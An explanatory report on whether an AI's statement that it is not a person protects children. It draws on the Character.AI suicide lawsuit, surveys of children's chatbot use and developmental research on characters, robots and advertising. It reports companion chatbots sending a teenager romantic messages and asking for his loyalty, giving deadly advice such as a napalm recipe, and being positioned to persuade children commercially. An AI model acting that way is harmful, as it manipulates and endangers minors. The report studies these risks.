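# Does an AI telling children it is not a person protect them?

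## What the statement is meant to protect children from

Many products now talk with children, including chatbots such as ChatGPT, voice assistants, robots, and toys with a language model inside. All of these are conversational agents. Some are companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations, often as a character with a name and a history. Companies commonly attach an identity disclosure to these products, a short statement that the user is dealing with an AI and not a human, and lawmakers increasingly require one. People expect the disclosure to protect children, but not always from the same danger.

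### The Setzer case

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide on 28 February 2024. He had spent his last months talking to characters on Character.AI, an app where users create and chat with fictional personas. His mother sued the company, its two founders and Google that October. She alleged in *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship, Negligence, Filial Loss of Consortium* (Garcia, 2024) that the product was defectively designed, that the company had failed to warn children and parents of the danger, and that it had marketed the app as "AIs that feel alive". According to her lawyers at Tech Justice Law, characters sent the boy romantic messages, one asked him to stay loyal to it, and the app's safeguards failed when he wrote about suicide. They say he was exchanging messages with a character immediately before he died.

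Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times in October 2024 that the app displayed a line above every chat reminding users that "everything Characters say is made up", and that the boy knew there was no human on the other side. When the lawsuit became public, the company announced a revised disclaimer reminding users that the AI is not a real person, according to NBC News' *Lawsuit claims Character.AI is responsible for teen's suicide*. The earlier line had addressed whether the characters' words were true, not what was producing them. The company had also recently added a pop-up that directs users to a suicide prevention line in response to terms of self-harm.

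The family's suit settled before trial, so no court tested the allegations or ruled on whether the line above the chat was an adequate warning. In May 2025 the federal judge had dismissed part of the suit and let the rest proceed, at a stage where a court takes the alleged facts as true. A filing of 7 January 2026 disclosed a settlement with all the defendants, who also settled with four other families, according to Duffy, in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The companies did not disclose the terms, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

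Character.AI had already ended open-ended chat for minors in November 2025. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The app is still running while the company looks for a buyer. It will close if none appears, the company wrote in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). The bankruptcy court approved the bidding rules on 4 November, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

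### How many children use chatbots, and for what

Setzer used a specialised app, but most children meet conversational agents in general-purpose products, and they start young. *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026) gives the newest national figures for the United States, from a survey of 1,211 children aged 9 to 17 by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies and campaigns on children's media. In the survey, 36% of 9-year-olds, 55% of 11-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds had used an AI chatbot or companion. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13.

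An earlier survey by the same organisation, of 1,204 children in March 2026, gives a higher number for the youngest group: 58% of 9-to-12-year-olds had used a chatbot, against "nearly half" in the later one. The later survey was largely about leisure media, so it may have missed some use at school. The March survey, published as Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), is the more useful of the two on what children do with AI. Among those who use any AI at all, these percentages had ever used it for each purpose:

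| Purpose | Ages 9–12 | Ages 13–15 | Ages 16–17 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fun or entertainment | 91 | 84 | 91 |
| Schoolwork | 74 | 91 | 94 |
| Information or advice about health or body | 42 | 60 | 75 |
| Advice on decisions about the future | 36 | 54 | 64 |
| Practising conversations or social skills | 35 | 40 | 50 |
| Discussing feelings or personal problems | 29 | 39 | 48 |

Across all ages, the last row comes to 37% of AI users, or roughly a third of all children aged 9 to 17. But only 5% of all the children said they would turn first to a chatbot about feelings or personal problems, while 56% said they would turn first to a trusted adult.

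Surveys differ widely on how many teenagers use chatbots in more intimate ways. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), which surveyed 13-to-17-year-olds in autumn 2025, found that only 12% had used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, which reported on a 2025 survey, found that 72% had tried an "AI companion". Different definitions probably explain much of the gap. Michael Robb, who co-wrote the Common Sense Media study, has presented the description its respondents saw, which defined a companion as something you can chat with about your day, talk through feelings with, role-play with or use to build a custom character. A teenager who once told a chatbot about a bad day could reasonably have answered yes. The 72% is therefore a poor estimate of how many teenagers have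 a lasting relationship with a character, and Pew's 12% may leave out children who discuss their problems with a chatbot but would not call it "support".

The highest figures come from the JED Foundation, a youth mental health charity. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reported that 90% of the 5,500 students JED surveyed had used a chatbot, and that nearly two-thirds had used one both for schoolwork and for company or when in distress. But the students came from 21 schools and districts enrolled with JED (The Jed Foundation, 2026), so they do not represent the whole country.

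### Forms the statement can take

A company that wants to tell these children what they are talking to has several ways of doing it.

- A permanent label stays in view for as long as the conversation lasts, like the line above Character.AI's chats.
- An opening notice appears on the screen, or the agent speaks it, once at the start.
- A timed reminder repeats the identity disclosure at intervals during the conversation, for instance every hour.
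- A truthful answer when asked comes only if the child puts the question ("Are you real?"). It requires the agent to drop a character's role for a moment, if it is playing one.
- A capacity disclosure states what the machine lacks, such as feelings, self-awareness or the ability to care. "I am a computer program, and I can't miss you when you're gone" is an example.

The capacity disclosure differs from the rest in its content, and a designer can deliver it as a label, a notice, a reminder or an answer. Timing and content are separate choices, so a law or company policy that requires "disclosure" may specify only one of them. Character.AI's original line was a permanent label, but it warned about fiction, so readers had to infer both that no human was typing and that the character felt nothing.

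### Five harms

An identity disclosure most directly addresses the harm of mistaking a machine for a human. A child who thinks a person is typing may feel obliged to keep answering, or may count on promises that no one is there to keep. The surveys above cannot show how common this is. Common Sense Media opened its questionnaire with a definition of AI and then asked about AI use, so a child who had taken a chatbot for a person would not have known to report it.

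A child can also become emotionally dependent on an agent without being mistaken about what it is. The child relies on it for comfort or company and finds it hard to stop, or begins to prefer it to people. In the March survey, 11% of young AI users agreed that AI sometimes understands them better than most people do, as did 25% of those who had discussed their feelings with it. One in five said that a month without AI would be hard, as did 42% of daily users, though some of them surely meant that they would miss its help with homework.

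Researchers have not settled whether such use makes children worse off. In the same survey, 54% of daily users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of children who used AI less than once a month or never. JED found that students who turn to AI when distressed report poorer mental health and more past suicidal thoughts and attempts. Its head of research, Kayla Anderson, told NPR that the data cannot show whether the AI contributes to the distress or the distress leads students to the AI. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, thinks, based on preliminary evidence, that both may be happening.

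A child may also confide in an agent by telling it personal matters. The company then holds the child's words and may use them, and the adults who could help may never hear them. About a quarter of teenagers who use AI companions have shared personal information with one, according to *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, a summary by the California School Boards Association (CSBA). RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) is based on a survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21. Of those who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot, nearly two-thirds had told no one, as the Houston television station KPRC (2026) reported. Most of them also found the advice helpful, so confiding is not always harmful.

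Of the five risks, commercial persuasion has the least evidence. An agent that a child likes is well placed to recommend a product, sell a subscription or keep the child talking. Garcia claimed that Character.AI profited from children through subscription fees and, more significantly, through the personal data they supplied. Time spent on the app affects both. In her testimony to the Senate, Garcia (2025) cited public reports that users spend an average of more than two hours a day with the app's characters.

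The last harm is trust in wrong or dangerous advice. When Common Sense Media (2025) assessed the companion platforms Character.AI, Nomi and Replika, the systems easily produced advice that could have been deadly if followed, and one companion shared a recipe for napalm. The Jed Foundation's *When AI Hurts the Youth It Claims to Help* reports that ChatGPT, a general chatbot, produced harmful content in response to more than half of 1,200 test prompts from the Center for Countering Digital Hate. Companies have since replaced those models, so the rates are out of date. In March 2026, though, 17% of young chatbot users still said that a chatbot had shown them something not OK or not meant for their age, and only a third of those had told a trusted adult about the latest occasion.

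### From noticing to less harm

For a statement to reduce any of these harms by way of the child's own mind, seven things have to happen:

1. The child notices the statement.
2. The child understands it.
3. The child believes it.
4. The child remembers it at the moment that matters.
5. The child feels or judges differently because of it.
6. The child acts differently.
7. The child comes to less harm as a result.

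Even if each of the seven steps usually holds, the statement can fail to protect most children. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each step holds for 80% of the children for whom the previous one held. The statement then protects 0.8⁷ of them, or about 21%. At 90% a step, it protects about 48%. The real rates will differ by step and by harm, and the statement can also work by another route, such as when a parent reads it over the child's shoulder. The steps still help to locate a failure, and each of the five harms has a step where failure is likely.

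A nine-year-old may talk to an AI character by voice while the phone lies face down on the bed. The label is correctly placed on the screen, but she never sees it. If she thinks the voice is a person's, the label has failed at the first step, which is letting her know that it isn't.

The statement may not protect children from commercial persuasion because they may not think of it when they are asked to buy something. Suppose a boy taps away an opening notice that says the AI is not a person and starts an adventure story. Forty minutes later, the character offers to reveal the secret of the castle if he buys more credits. By then he is thinking about the castle, and although he could repeat the notice if someone asked him, nobody does.

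One child in the March survey wrote, "ChatGPT is my friend." That child used the product's name and was answering a questionnaire about AI, so the child had probably noticed, understood and believed that ChatGPT is not a person, but still felt it was a friend. For emotional dependence, the doubtful step is the fifth, in which what a child believes changes what the child feels.

The statement can also fail at the same step when the danger is wrong advice. In that survey, 42% of the children thought that AI can tell true things from false ones, and only 35% knew that it cannot. A twelve-year-old who thinks it can might ask how many painkillers are safe, see the words "I am an AI", and trust the answer more instead of less.

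When a child confides in an AI, the chain can fail at the end. The Jed Foundation reported that in a survey of over 1,300 people aged 13 to 24, 65% of those who had used generative AI for their mental health said they had turned to it because they had no one they trusted to confide in. A girl in that position might see a timed reminder late at night, take it to heart and stop typing. The first six steps would all have held, but she would no longer be confiding in anyone.

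## What children of different ages understand about characters and talking machines

Many conversational agents are machines playing a character, so a child needs to know something about both characters and machines to make use of the sentence "I am not a person". Since the 1920s, psychologists have studied how children understand characters. Research on how they understand talking machines is newer and has more gaps, and nearly all the work on chatbots built on language models dates from 2024 or later.

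### Characters at ages 3 to 5

Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist whose early studies still shape popular ideas about childhood, thought that children confuse fantasy with reality and dreams with waking life until about age 12. He also described animism, in which a child treats lifeless things such as the sun and moon as beings with intentions.

Later experiments put the age much lower. *Revisiting the Fantasy–Reality Distinction* (Woolley and Ghossainy, 2013) reviews evidence that 3-year-olds can already tell an imagined thing from a real one, a toy from the object it represents and a pretend action from a real action. The idea that animism is a fixed stage of childhood has not held up well either. The anthropologist Margaret Mead found that children on the Pacific island of Manus were less inclined to animism than the adults, and that boys there showed no interest in the personal guardian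 ghosts their parents told them about. *The Development of Anthropomorphism in Interaction* argues that Piaget mistook children's animistic remarks for beliefs. It compares the remarks to an adult's scolding the rain for spoiling a day's gardening. The adult talks to the rain as if it were naughty but doesn't believe that it is.

Young children still make plenty of mistakes when a researcher asks them outright what is real. Sharon and Woolley (2004), in *Do monsters dream?*, gave 64 children aged about 3 to 5 a set of pictures and three trays, for "real ones", "pretend ones" and ones they were not sure about. The children put fewer than half the pictures (46%) in the correct tray. These are the percentages who chose "real" for some of the figures:

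| Figure | Age 3 | Age 4 | Age 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A child | 50 | 71 | 82 |
| Dinosaur | 33 | 29 | 64 |
| Santa Claus | 44 | 76 | 71 |
| Easter Bunny | 44 | 35 | 81 |
| Monster | 39 | 29 | 24 |
| Superman | 33 | 35 | 14 |

The 3-year-olds sorted the pictures almost at random. By age 5, children were mostly right about monsters and Superman but mostly wrong about Santa and the Easter Bunny, the two figures that adults work hardest to make them believe in. The children put about a fifth of all the pictures in the "not sure" tray. Earlier studies offered only "real" and "pretend", so doubt was counted as belief or disbelief.

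The same children did much better on a less direct task, in which they answered 12 yes-or-no questions about each of six figures, such as whether it sleeps or eats dinner with its family. The 5-year-olds, like adults, attributed more human properties of every kind to the real figures than to the fantastical ones. The 4-year-olds did so for physical and social properties but not mental ones, and the 3-year-olds did not do so at all. So a 5-year-old may put Santa in the "real" tray without thinking of him as an ordinary man. Sharon and Woolley suggest that many preschoolers have an in-between category for such figures, which they will not call pretend but do not see as having many human properties.

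"Real" can mean genuine or existing in the real world, and young children often confuse the two. Bunce and Harris (2014), in *Is it real?*, showed 60 children two pictures at a time, for instance the television character Bob the Builder and a man in a Bob the Builder costume. They asked of each picture "Is this the real Bob the Builder?" and "Does this Bob the Builder live in the real world?" The right answers are opposite, since the cartoon is the genuine Bob but does not live in the real world. About two-thirds of the 4-year-olds got at least seven of eight answers right on the first question, but only 15% did on the second, compared with 45% of 5-year-olds and 95% of adults. The most common mistake was to answer the question about the real world as though it were about the genuine Bob. A 4-year-old who asks a chatbot "Are you the real Elsa?" may therefore want to know whether this is the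 genuine Elsa or an impostor, in which case the reply "I'm not real" would be misleading.

### Why adults and context sway the answer

Children have no way to check most of what they hear about, so they rely on other people and on the setting. In one experiment, researchers invented a being called the Candy Witch and told preschoolers about her. In some families, the child left out unwanted Halloween sweets at night and found a toy in their place, as if the witch had visited. About two-thirds of the children judged the witch to be real. Among those who had a visit, the older children believed in her more firmly than the younger ones, probably because they were better at reasoning from the evidence.

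Context also affects whether children think something is real. Woolley and Van Reet (2006), in *Effects of context on judgments concerning the reality status of novel entities*, told children about things they had never heard of. Children were more likely to judge a thing real if told that doctors use it than if told that dragons collect it. In one experiment, with 192 children aged 3 to 6, a definition that let the child work something out about the new thing helped more than one that only linked it with something familiar. The setting in which an adult presents a talking toy should therefore affect what a child makes of it, whatever the toy says about itself.

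Woolley and Ghossainy argue that researchers have paid too much attention to gullibility, since children also reject many things that exist. One child who had never heard of a galah, an Australian bird, said, "I doubt they exist." In research they cite, 4- and 6-year-olds tended to say that unfamiliar but possible machines, such as one that beeps when somebody walks into the room, were make-believe. Martarelli and Mast (2013), in *Is it real or is it fiction?*, tested children aged 3 to 8 and argued instead that children are biased towards calling things real. Both could be right about some children. When researchers asked children for their first guesses about whether six rare animals were real, many gave the same answer for nearly all of them. Among these children, the 4-year-olds more often guessed "pretend" and the 6-year-olds "real".

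### Characters from age 6 to the teens

Between 6 and 8, children get better at using the kind of story or programme to judge whether something is real. In one study, 5-year-olds tended to assume that what they saw on television had not happened in real life, and they could not tell whether the news was real. By 7, children were better at recognising that some programmes are factual. They still mistake unlikely events for impossible ones. In a study of odd but possible events, such as drinking onion juice, 4-year-olds correctly said "possible" 22% of the time, 5-year-olds 50% and 8-year-olds 65%.

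Fewer studies cover ages 9 to 12. Van Reet, Pinkham and Lillard (2015), in *The Effect of Realistic Contexts on Ontological Judgments of Novel Entities*, compared 10-year-olds with adults, 94 people in total. Both groups generally judged well, but both were more willing to accept an imaginary or unfamiliar thing as real when it came with an elaborate context. They conclude that context continues to influence such judgments after the preschool years. A chatbot character with a home town, a family and a long memory comes with much more context than a name on a picture card, though a 12-year-old will probably still say that the character is invented.

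### Knowing it is pretend does not switch off the feeling

In a study that Woolley and Ghossainy describe, researchers showed children frightening and neutral pictures and asked whether the events could happen in real life. Children who saw the frightening pictures tended to say no, and the most frightened children were the most likely to. Perhaps frightened children say "it isn't real" to calm themselves, but nothing in the study suggests that saying it made the fear go away.

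Affection does not depend on a mistake either. About 40% of the children in Sharon and Woolley's study reported having a pretend friend. The researchers scored each child on pretend friends, imaginative play and pretending to be somebody or something else. Children with high scores placed 54% of the pictures correctly, and those with low scores 40%. If children grew fond of invented friends, or imitated invented creatures, because they took them for real, the difference should have gone the other way. (Playing at being a dragon is admittedly milder than copying what a favourite character says or does, which the study did not measure.)

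A likely reason is that feelings respond to what a child sees, hears or pictures, while judging whether it is real is a separate step that takes effort. *Children's Reality Status Judgments of Digital Media* reports an experiment in which 5-to-7-year-olds judged whether television clips were real as accurately as adults, but took longer and showed more activity in the front of the brain. A child absorbed in a story has little reason to stop and make that judgment.

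### What children grant to robots and voice assistants

Young children attribute some human properties to a machine but not others. Kory-Westlund and Breazeal (2019), in *Assessing Children's Perceptions and Acceptance of a Social Robot*, had 86 children aged 3 to 8 talk with Tega, a small furry robot that a hidden person was operating. The children then arranged pictures along a line from a woman (position 1) to a table (position 10). On average they put Tega at 4.8, much closer to a cat (4.7) than to a computer (7.6), while a baby was at 2.5 and a teddy bear at 6.0.

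Individual children varied widely around the averages, placing Tega anywhere from 2 to 9. A second group, aged 4 to 7, met the robot at school over eight sessions. They placed it at 6.2 beforehand and 6.0 afterwards, close to the teddy bear, so more time with the robot hardly changed their placement. The gap between the two groups is a reason not to read much into any one position on the line.

*Between living and nonliving*, a study of humanoid robots, found that 3-year-olds attributed more psychological properties to the robots than 4- and 5-year-olds did. Children also attributed more of these properties to robots that responded to them than to robots that did not. Language-model chatbots respond to almost everything a child says, so this evidence suggests that children would attribute more psychological properties to them than to older toys.

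School-age children make finer distinctions. *Exploring children's exposure to voice assistants and their ontological conceptualizations* (Festerling, Siraj and Malmberg, 2022) brings together earlier findings on how children see assistants such as Alexa. Children rate them as quick and accurate with facts, and credit humans with common sense and creativity. Some think a robot can answer questions about electronics but would rather ask a human why people sleep or help each other. In one study, children expected an assistant to make them laugh but were utterly disturbed by the idea of one that could laugh itself.

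Children's beliefs about a machine include more than its animacy, the degree to which they judge it to be alive. Festerling and colleagues separate biology (does it grow and die?), intelligence (does it know things and solve problems?) and psychology (does it have intentions and feelings towards others?). A child can answer no to the first and yes to the other two. Some children have said that people make robots, own them and can break them, while others have objected to shutting a robot away in a closet.

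### A new category, or a stage on the way?

The psychologist Peter Kahn and colleagues have proposed that children who grow up with talking machines place them in a category of their own, neither living nor non-living. They call this the new ontological category hypothesis ("ontological" means concerning the basic kinds of thing there are). On this view, a child sees a voice assistant as a single kind of thing rather than a mix of person and appliance. These children would keep the category as adults, and later generations would classify things differently from earlier ones.

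The rival view is that children's mixed answers reflect temporary confusion, and that as they learn how machines work, they will adopt the ordinary adult view that a programmed device has essentially no psychology. Its supporters can point out that younger children attribute more psychological qualities to machines than older children do. Those who think children are forming a new category reply that children still place a robot between humans and computers even after researchers have told them what it lacks.

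Talk of convergence assumes that there is a correct end point, and that assumption is philosophically disputed. *Anthropomorphizing Technology*, a review of research on children and voice assistants, connects the new-category proposal with pragmatism, the school of philosophy that judges ideas by how well they work in experience. A pragmatist does not have to assume that all children are developing towards one true classification.

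The existing evidence cannot settle the matter. When children place things on a line between a woman and a table, almost any unfamiliar thing will end up near the middle, whether the child has a new category for it, is torn between two old ones or does not know. Sharon and Woolley needed a "not sure" tray to tell doubt from belief, and the line has no such option. Most studies also compare children of different ages at one time, whereas the proposal is about what the same children will think as adults. Both sides agree that many children today will not infer from "not a person" that the machine has no thoughts or feelings, which is what matters most for an identity disclosure.

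### What the chatbot studies add

Jayathilake and Ma (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots*, reviewed 35 studies, published between 2022 and August 2025, of children under 18 using chatbots built on language models. They examined anthropomorphism, which means attributing human thoughts, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. In 20 of the studies, children formed a social tie with the chatbot, as a friend, teacher, teammate or parental figure. In 12, they explained its failures in human terms, for instance by saying that a silent chatbot was tired or hungry. Ten studies used characters that did not look human, including a tree, an emu and a lagoon, and children anthropomorphised these too. The reviewers infer that fluent conversation is enough to trigger anthropomorphism. If so, giving a chatbot a robot's face will do little to prevent it.

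In eight of the studies, the review found what it calls "dual consciousness", meaning that a child holds two views of the chatbot at once. In its example, a child says correctly that "it's programmed by humans" but still asks the chatbot what its favourite colour is or whether it is happy. Other children described a chatbot as made by humans but able to think for itself.

The finding fits the older research on characters, but it is less clear than the label suggests. The reviewers call the double view a "cognitive dissonance" in one place, which would be a conflict the child might want to resolve, and a "suspension of disbelief" in another, which would be a game the child is happy to play. A child who asks a machine its favourite colour could also be testing it or just being polite. Most of the 35 studies were at least partly qualitative, and most involved only one session or a few, so they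 show what children said and did when they first met the machines but cannot show whether the double view lasts.

The review's claims about age need particular care. It describes dual consciousness as "largely absent" in children of about 2 to 7, but its own table lists two of the four forms in that group: comparing the chatbot with other technology, and seeing it as both man-made and autonomous. The table does not show the youngest group recognizing a chatbot's disclaimers, such as a reply that begins "As an AI language model", but this finding rests on only two studies. When a study covered several of Piaget's stages, the review counted the findings under each stage, so a remark by a 9-year-old could appear as evidence about 6-year-olds. Few of the studies included children under 6, whereas 21 included 12-year-olds.

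### Telling stories with a red panda

Kim, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot*, studied the age group that the review mostly lacks. They invited 23 children aged 5 and 6 to a laboratory to make up stories with Fluffo, an animated red panda that ran on GPT-4. A researcher checked everything Fluffo was going to say. Each child told a story with Fluffo alone and with a parent alone, in varying order, and then with both together, for up to ten minutes each time. Afterwards the children answered yes-or-no questions about what Fluffo and their parent could do. Each score below counts the yes answers out of five:

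| Ability | Fluffo, average | Fluffo, lowest to highest | Parent, average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding and learning | 4.4 | 2 to 5 | 4.9 |
| Seeing, hearing and other senses | 4.0 | 2 to 5 | 5.0 |
| Pretending and joking | 3.7 | 1 to 5 | 4.6 |
| Feelings such as happiness and sadness | 3.6 | 0 to 5 | 4.9 |

The children rated their parents higher on every measure, so they did not mistake Fluffo the panda for a person, but they still credited it with most of the qualities of a mind. They disagreed most about feelings. At least one child said Fluffo had none of the five feelings, and another said it had all of them.

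The set-up may explain some of this. The researchers introduced Fluffo as living in the nearby mountains, and families asked about its favourite food. A child who then said that Fluffo can be sad may have been answering from inside the story, as a child might say that Cinderella was sad. Children this young also tend to say yes to questions, and Sharon and Woolley had to drop two 3-year-olds who said yes to everything. But the lower scores for Fluffo show that these children were not saying yes indiscriminately.

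The study's evidence on parents comes mainly from brain measurements, with usable data from 18 children who wore a cap that tracks blood flow with near-infrared light. The researchers looked at a region at the front of the brain that is active when people think about other minds. With Fluffo alone, children who credited it with more ability to see and hear showed more activity there (a correlation of 0.68). When the parent joined in, the same children showed less (−0.66). Kim and colleagues suggest that a parent helps the child make sense of the chatbot, so the child has less to work out.

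That is plausible, but the joint session always came last, when Fluffo was no longer new. The study also measured each session against the average of all three, so a high value in one tends to lower the others, and the two correlations are not independent evidence. Children with more activity in the session alone with Fluffo reported feeling more scared at the end of the visit, but nearly all of them were happy and they were asked only once. All 23 children were White, most of their parents had degrees, and only two of the children had used an AI chatbot before. The study supports the conclusion that some 5- and 6-year-olds attribute a good deal of mind to a friendly chatbot, but it did not test whether a parent's explanation changes this.

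### Older children and teenagers

Children anthropomorphize machines less as they get older, but they may not trust what machines say any less. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which older children were less influenced by a machine's human-like features than younger ones but more likely to trust its information. In the paper's own study, 115 children and teenagers built chatbots and set how confident each should sound. Those aged 10 to 13 chose more confidence than those aged 14 to 18. Some of the younger group built chatbots that gave wrong answers on purpose and still called them trustworthy, because the chatbots did what their makers intended. The older students linked trust to whether a chatbot is open about its limits. There were only 24 students in the younger group and 15 in the older, so this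 only hints at a difference. But it shows that a 12-year-old can understand that people program a chatbot and draw a conclusion from this that an adult would not expect.

Most 16-year-olds already know that ChatGPT is software. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026), a synthesis of research and expert consultations, argues that teenagers will relate to such systems socially "whether developers intend it or not". Teenagers can reason well when calm, but their judgment suffers more than an adult's when emotion or the approval of others is at stake, and a chatbot that is always available and agreeable offers plenty of approval. The synthesis also cites a British survey in which 35% of chatbot users aged 9 to 17 said that talking to one felt like talking to a friend. The figure was 50% among children with special educational needs or a health condition that requires professional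 help. A child can feel this way and still know that a chatbot is not a person, so the survey does not show that a third of young users are confused.

### What a child can take from "I am not a person"

These studies measured what children understand, but none tested an AI's statement that it is not a person. They suggest which parts of that statement a child could understand at each age.

**Ages 3 to 5.** Children this age know the word "person", but "I'm not a person" often denies something they never thought. A red panda is obviously not a person, but neither is a cat, and cats have feelings. A 3-year-old probably gets nothing useful from the sentence. A 5-year-old may accept that Fluffo is a different kind of thing from Mum and still assume it can be lonely. "I'm not real" would be worse, given what "real" means to many children this age. They are likely to learn more from a parent who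 says plainly what Fluffo is and doesn't play along when it claims to live in the mountains.

Children aged 6 to 8 can use "not a person" to distinguish the agent from people, and many can add that people made it. They do not reliably conclude that it has no feelings, so a disclosure about its capacities would have to say so. Some may not believe an unfamiliar explanation, since 6-year-olds readily dismiss machines they have never come across. Children this age also differ enough that, after hearing the same sentence, one classmate could group the agent with a cat and another with a computer.

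Most children aged 9 to 12 can probably understand the whole sentence "I am not a person", recognise it as a standard disclaimer and compare the chatbot with a search engine. But they may overestimate the chatbot's accuracy, because an 11-year-old could take the sentence to mean that it does not make human mistakes.

**Ages 13 to 17.** Teenagers can understand the disclosure and its implications, including that there is nobody on the other end to care about them. Most already know that an AI is not a person. A disclosure can still correct the occasional teenager who mistakes a chatbot for a human, but for the others any benefit would have to come from being reminded at the right moment.

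## When children recognise that someone is trying to persuade them

Children who know that a chatbot is a machine may still not realise that a company can earn money from what it tells them. Researchers have studied a similar problem in advertising since the late 1960s. They have asked at what age children notice that someone is trying to influence them, and whether noticing helps them resist.

### The Persuasion Knowledge Model

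Much of this research now builds on a theory from consumer psychology. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, pointed out that earlier theories had ignored what ordinary people know about persuasion. In their model, a persuader and a target each pursue their own goals, and the target draws on persuasion knowledge, which is their knowledge of when, why and how others try to influence them. Nielsen, Bellger and Siems trace the idea to Wright's earlier work on the "schemer schema", his term for consumers' scepticism towards marketers.

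Suppose a shop assistant tells a customer that a coat suits her. She is pleased until she remembers that he earns commission, and then she hears the compliment as a sales tactic. Friestad and Wright call this shift a "change of meaning". She can now allow for his motive when she decides, but she may still buy the coat. Their model describes how people cope with persuasion, and resisting is only one way of coping.

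Children lack adults' years of practice with salespeople, so researchers who applied the model to them divided the knowledge into parts that might develop at different ages. In their review *Considering Children's Advertising Literacy from a Methodological Point of View*, Zarouali, De Pauw and colleagues (2018) describe three kinds of "advertising literacy". Cognitive literacy is recognising an advertisement and understanding what it is for. Affective literacy is noticing the feelings an advertisement produces and being able to control them. Moral literacy is judging whether its methods are fair. Nearly all the research with children concerns the cognitive kind. Zarouali and colleagues also distinguish having this knowledge from recalling it while an advertisement is running, and criticise many studies for treating the two as one.

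Cognitive literacy develops in steps. Moses (2009), in *Research on Child Development*, used findings on how children come to understand other people's minds to predict the earliest age for several of them, supposing a simple advertisement with an obvious purpose. Studies of real advertising mostly find higher ages:

| What the child can do | Earliest age predicted | Age found in studies |
| --- | --- | --- |
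| Tell an advertisement from a programme | Early preschool years | 4–5 |
| See that somebody wants to sell something (selling intent) | 3 | By about 8; 3–6 in a disputed picture test |
| See that somebody is trying to change what people want or believe (persuasive intent) | 4–6 | 7–8 at the earliest; after 10 for most children in one interview study |
| See that the message is one-sided | 6–8 | 7–8 at the earliest; few studies |
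| Recognise particular tactics | No prediction | Probably 9–12 and later; few studies |
| Use the knowledge without a prompt | No prediction | Not reliable at 8–12 |

### From spotting the advertisement to seeing its purpose

In a review for the American Psychological Association, *Report of the APA Task Force on Advertising and Children*, Wilcox, Kunkel and colleagues (2004) concluded that children under 4 or 5 do not consistently tell commercials from the programmes around them, and often explain a commercial as if it were a scene in the programme. Ali (2008), in *The development of children's understanding of advertisements on television and the Internet*, puts the age at which children can tell them apart at about 4.

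Children who can tell commercials from programmes rely at first on surface features, such as commercials being shorter or funnier. An announcement like "We'll be right back after these messages" generally doesn't help, probably because it looks much like the programme and often features the same characters. Telling the two apart is especially hard when a character from the programme advertises a product, as when Fred Flintstone promotes Fruity Pebbles cereal during a break in *The Flintstones*. The US broadcasting regulator restricts this practice, known as host-selling, in children's programmes.

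The next two steps are easy to confuse. Selling intent is the aim of getting someone to buy, and persuasive intent is the aim of changing what someone thinks or wants. A girl understands the selling intent of a cereal commercial when she knows that the company wants her family to buy the box. To understand its persuasive intent, she has to see that the company put a cartoon tiger in the commercial to make her want the cereal. A further step is to see that the company will have left out anything that might put her off.

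Moses infers the ages from what each step requires. Children know by age 2 that other people can want different things from them, so a 3-year-old should be able to understand that someone wants her to buy a toy. At 4 or 5, children begin to reason about beliefs, including false ones, and can start to see that someone might be trying to change theirs. Between about 5 and 7, they begin to see that people interpret information rather than just take it in. They need this insight to understand that a seller's account may be slanted.

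Children take longer to apply these ideas. Wilcox and colleagues describe research in which preschoolers understood buying much earlier than selling. In another study, 6-year-olds could not describe themselves favourably to improve their chances of getting onto a team. Children who don't yet slant a description of themselves will probably struggle to notice when a company slants its description of a product.

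### Pictures, interviews and questionnaires

Estimates of when children understand persuasion differ by several years, and much of the difference comes from how researchers test it. In a controversial study from 1980, children aged 3 to 6 watched a commercial and then chose between two pictures to show what it was meant to make them do. One picture showed a mother and child buying cereal in a supermarket, and the other showed a child watching television. About 80% chose the supermarket, and the researchers concluded that children this young understood persuasive intent.

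But a child who guesses between two pictures will be right half the time, and some children may have chosen the supermarket picture only because it showed the product. Wilcox and colleagues report that numerous attempts to replicate the result failed. Even if the result had been replicated, it would have shown at most that the children understood selling intent, since the correct picture was of someone shopping.

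Interviews give much higher ages. In a study at the University of Sheffield, no 6-year-old described advertising as an attempt to persuade, and only one in four 8-year-olds and one in three 10-year-olds did. These figures appear in *Children and commercial communications* (2014), a literature review from the Advertising Association. The association is the British advertising industry's trade body, so it has no obvious reason to make children look more vulnerable than they are. Interviews can underestimate children, though, because some know more than they can put into words.

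Questionnaires, which researchers mostly use with children from about age 9, can overestimate what children understand. One includes the question, "Are TV commercials there to make you buy the advertised products?" A child who had never thought about this can find the idea sensible and say yes. When Zarouali and colleagues wrote their review, they knew of only one validated questionnaire on children's advertising literacy, for ages 8 to 12. It mixes questions about a commercial the child has just seen with questions about commercials in general, so researchers cannot tell from the score whether a child only has the knowledge or also uses it.

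The three methods therefore measure different abilities: picking out the right idea, putting it into words and agreeing with it. In a conversation with a chatbot, nobody offers the child a set of pictures or a statement to agree with, so the child has to come up with the idea. Interviews come closest to that situation, which is a reason to give more weight to the higher ages.

### Tactics, and thinking of them in time

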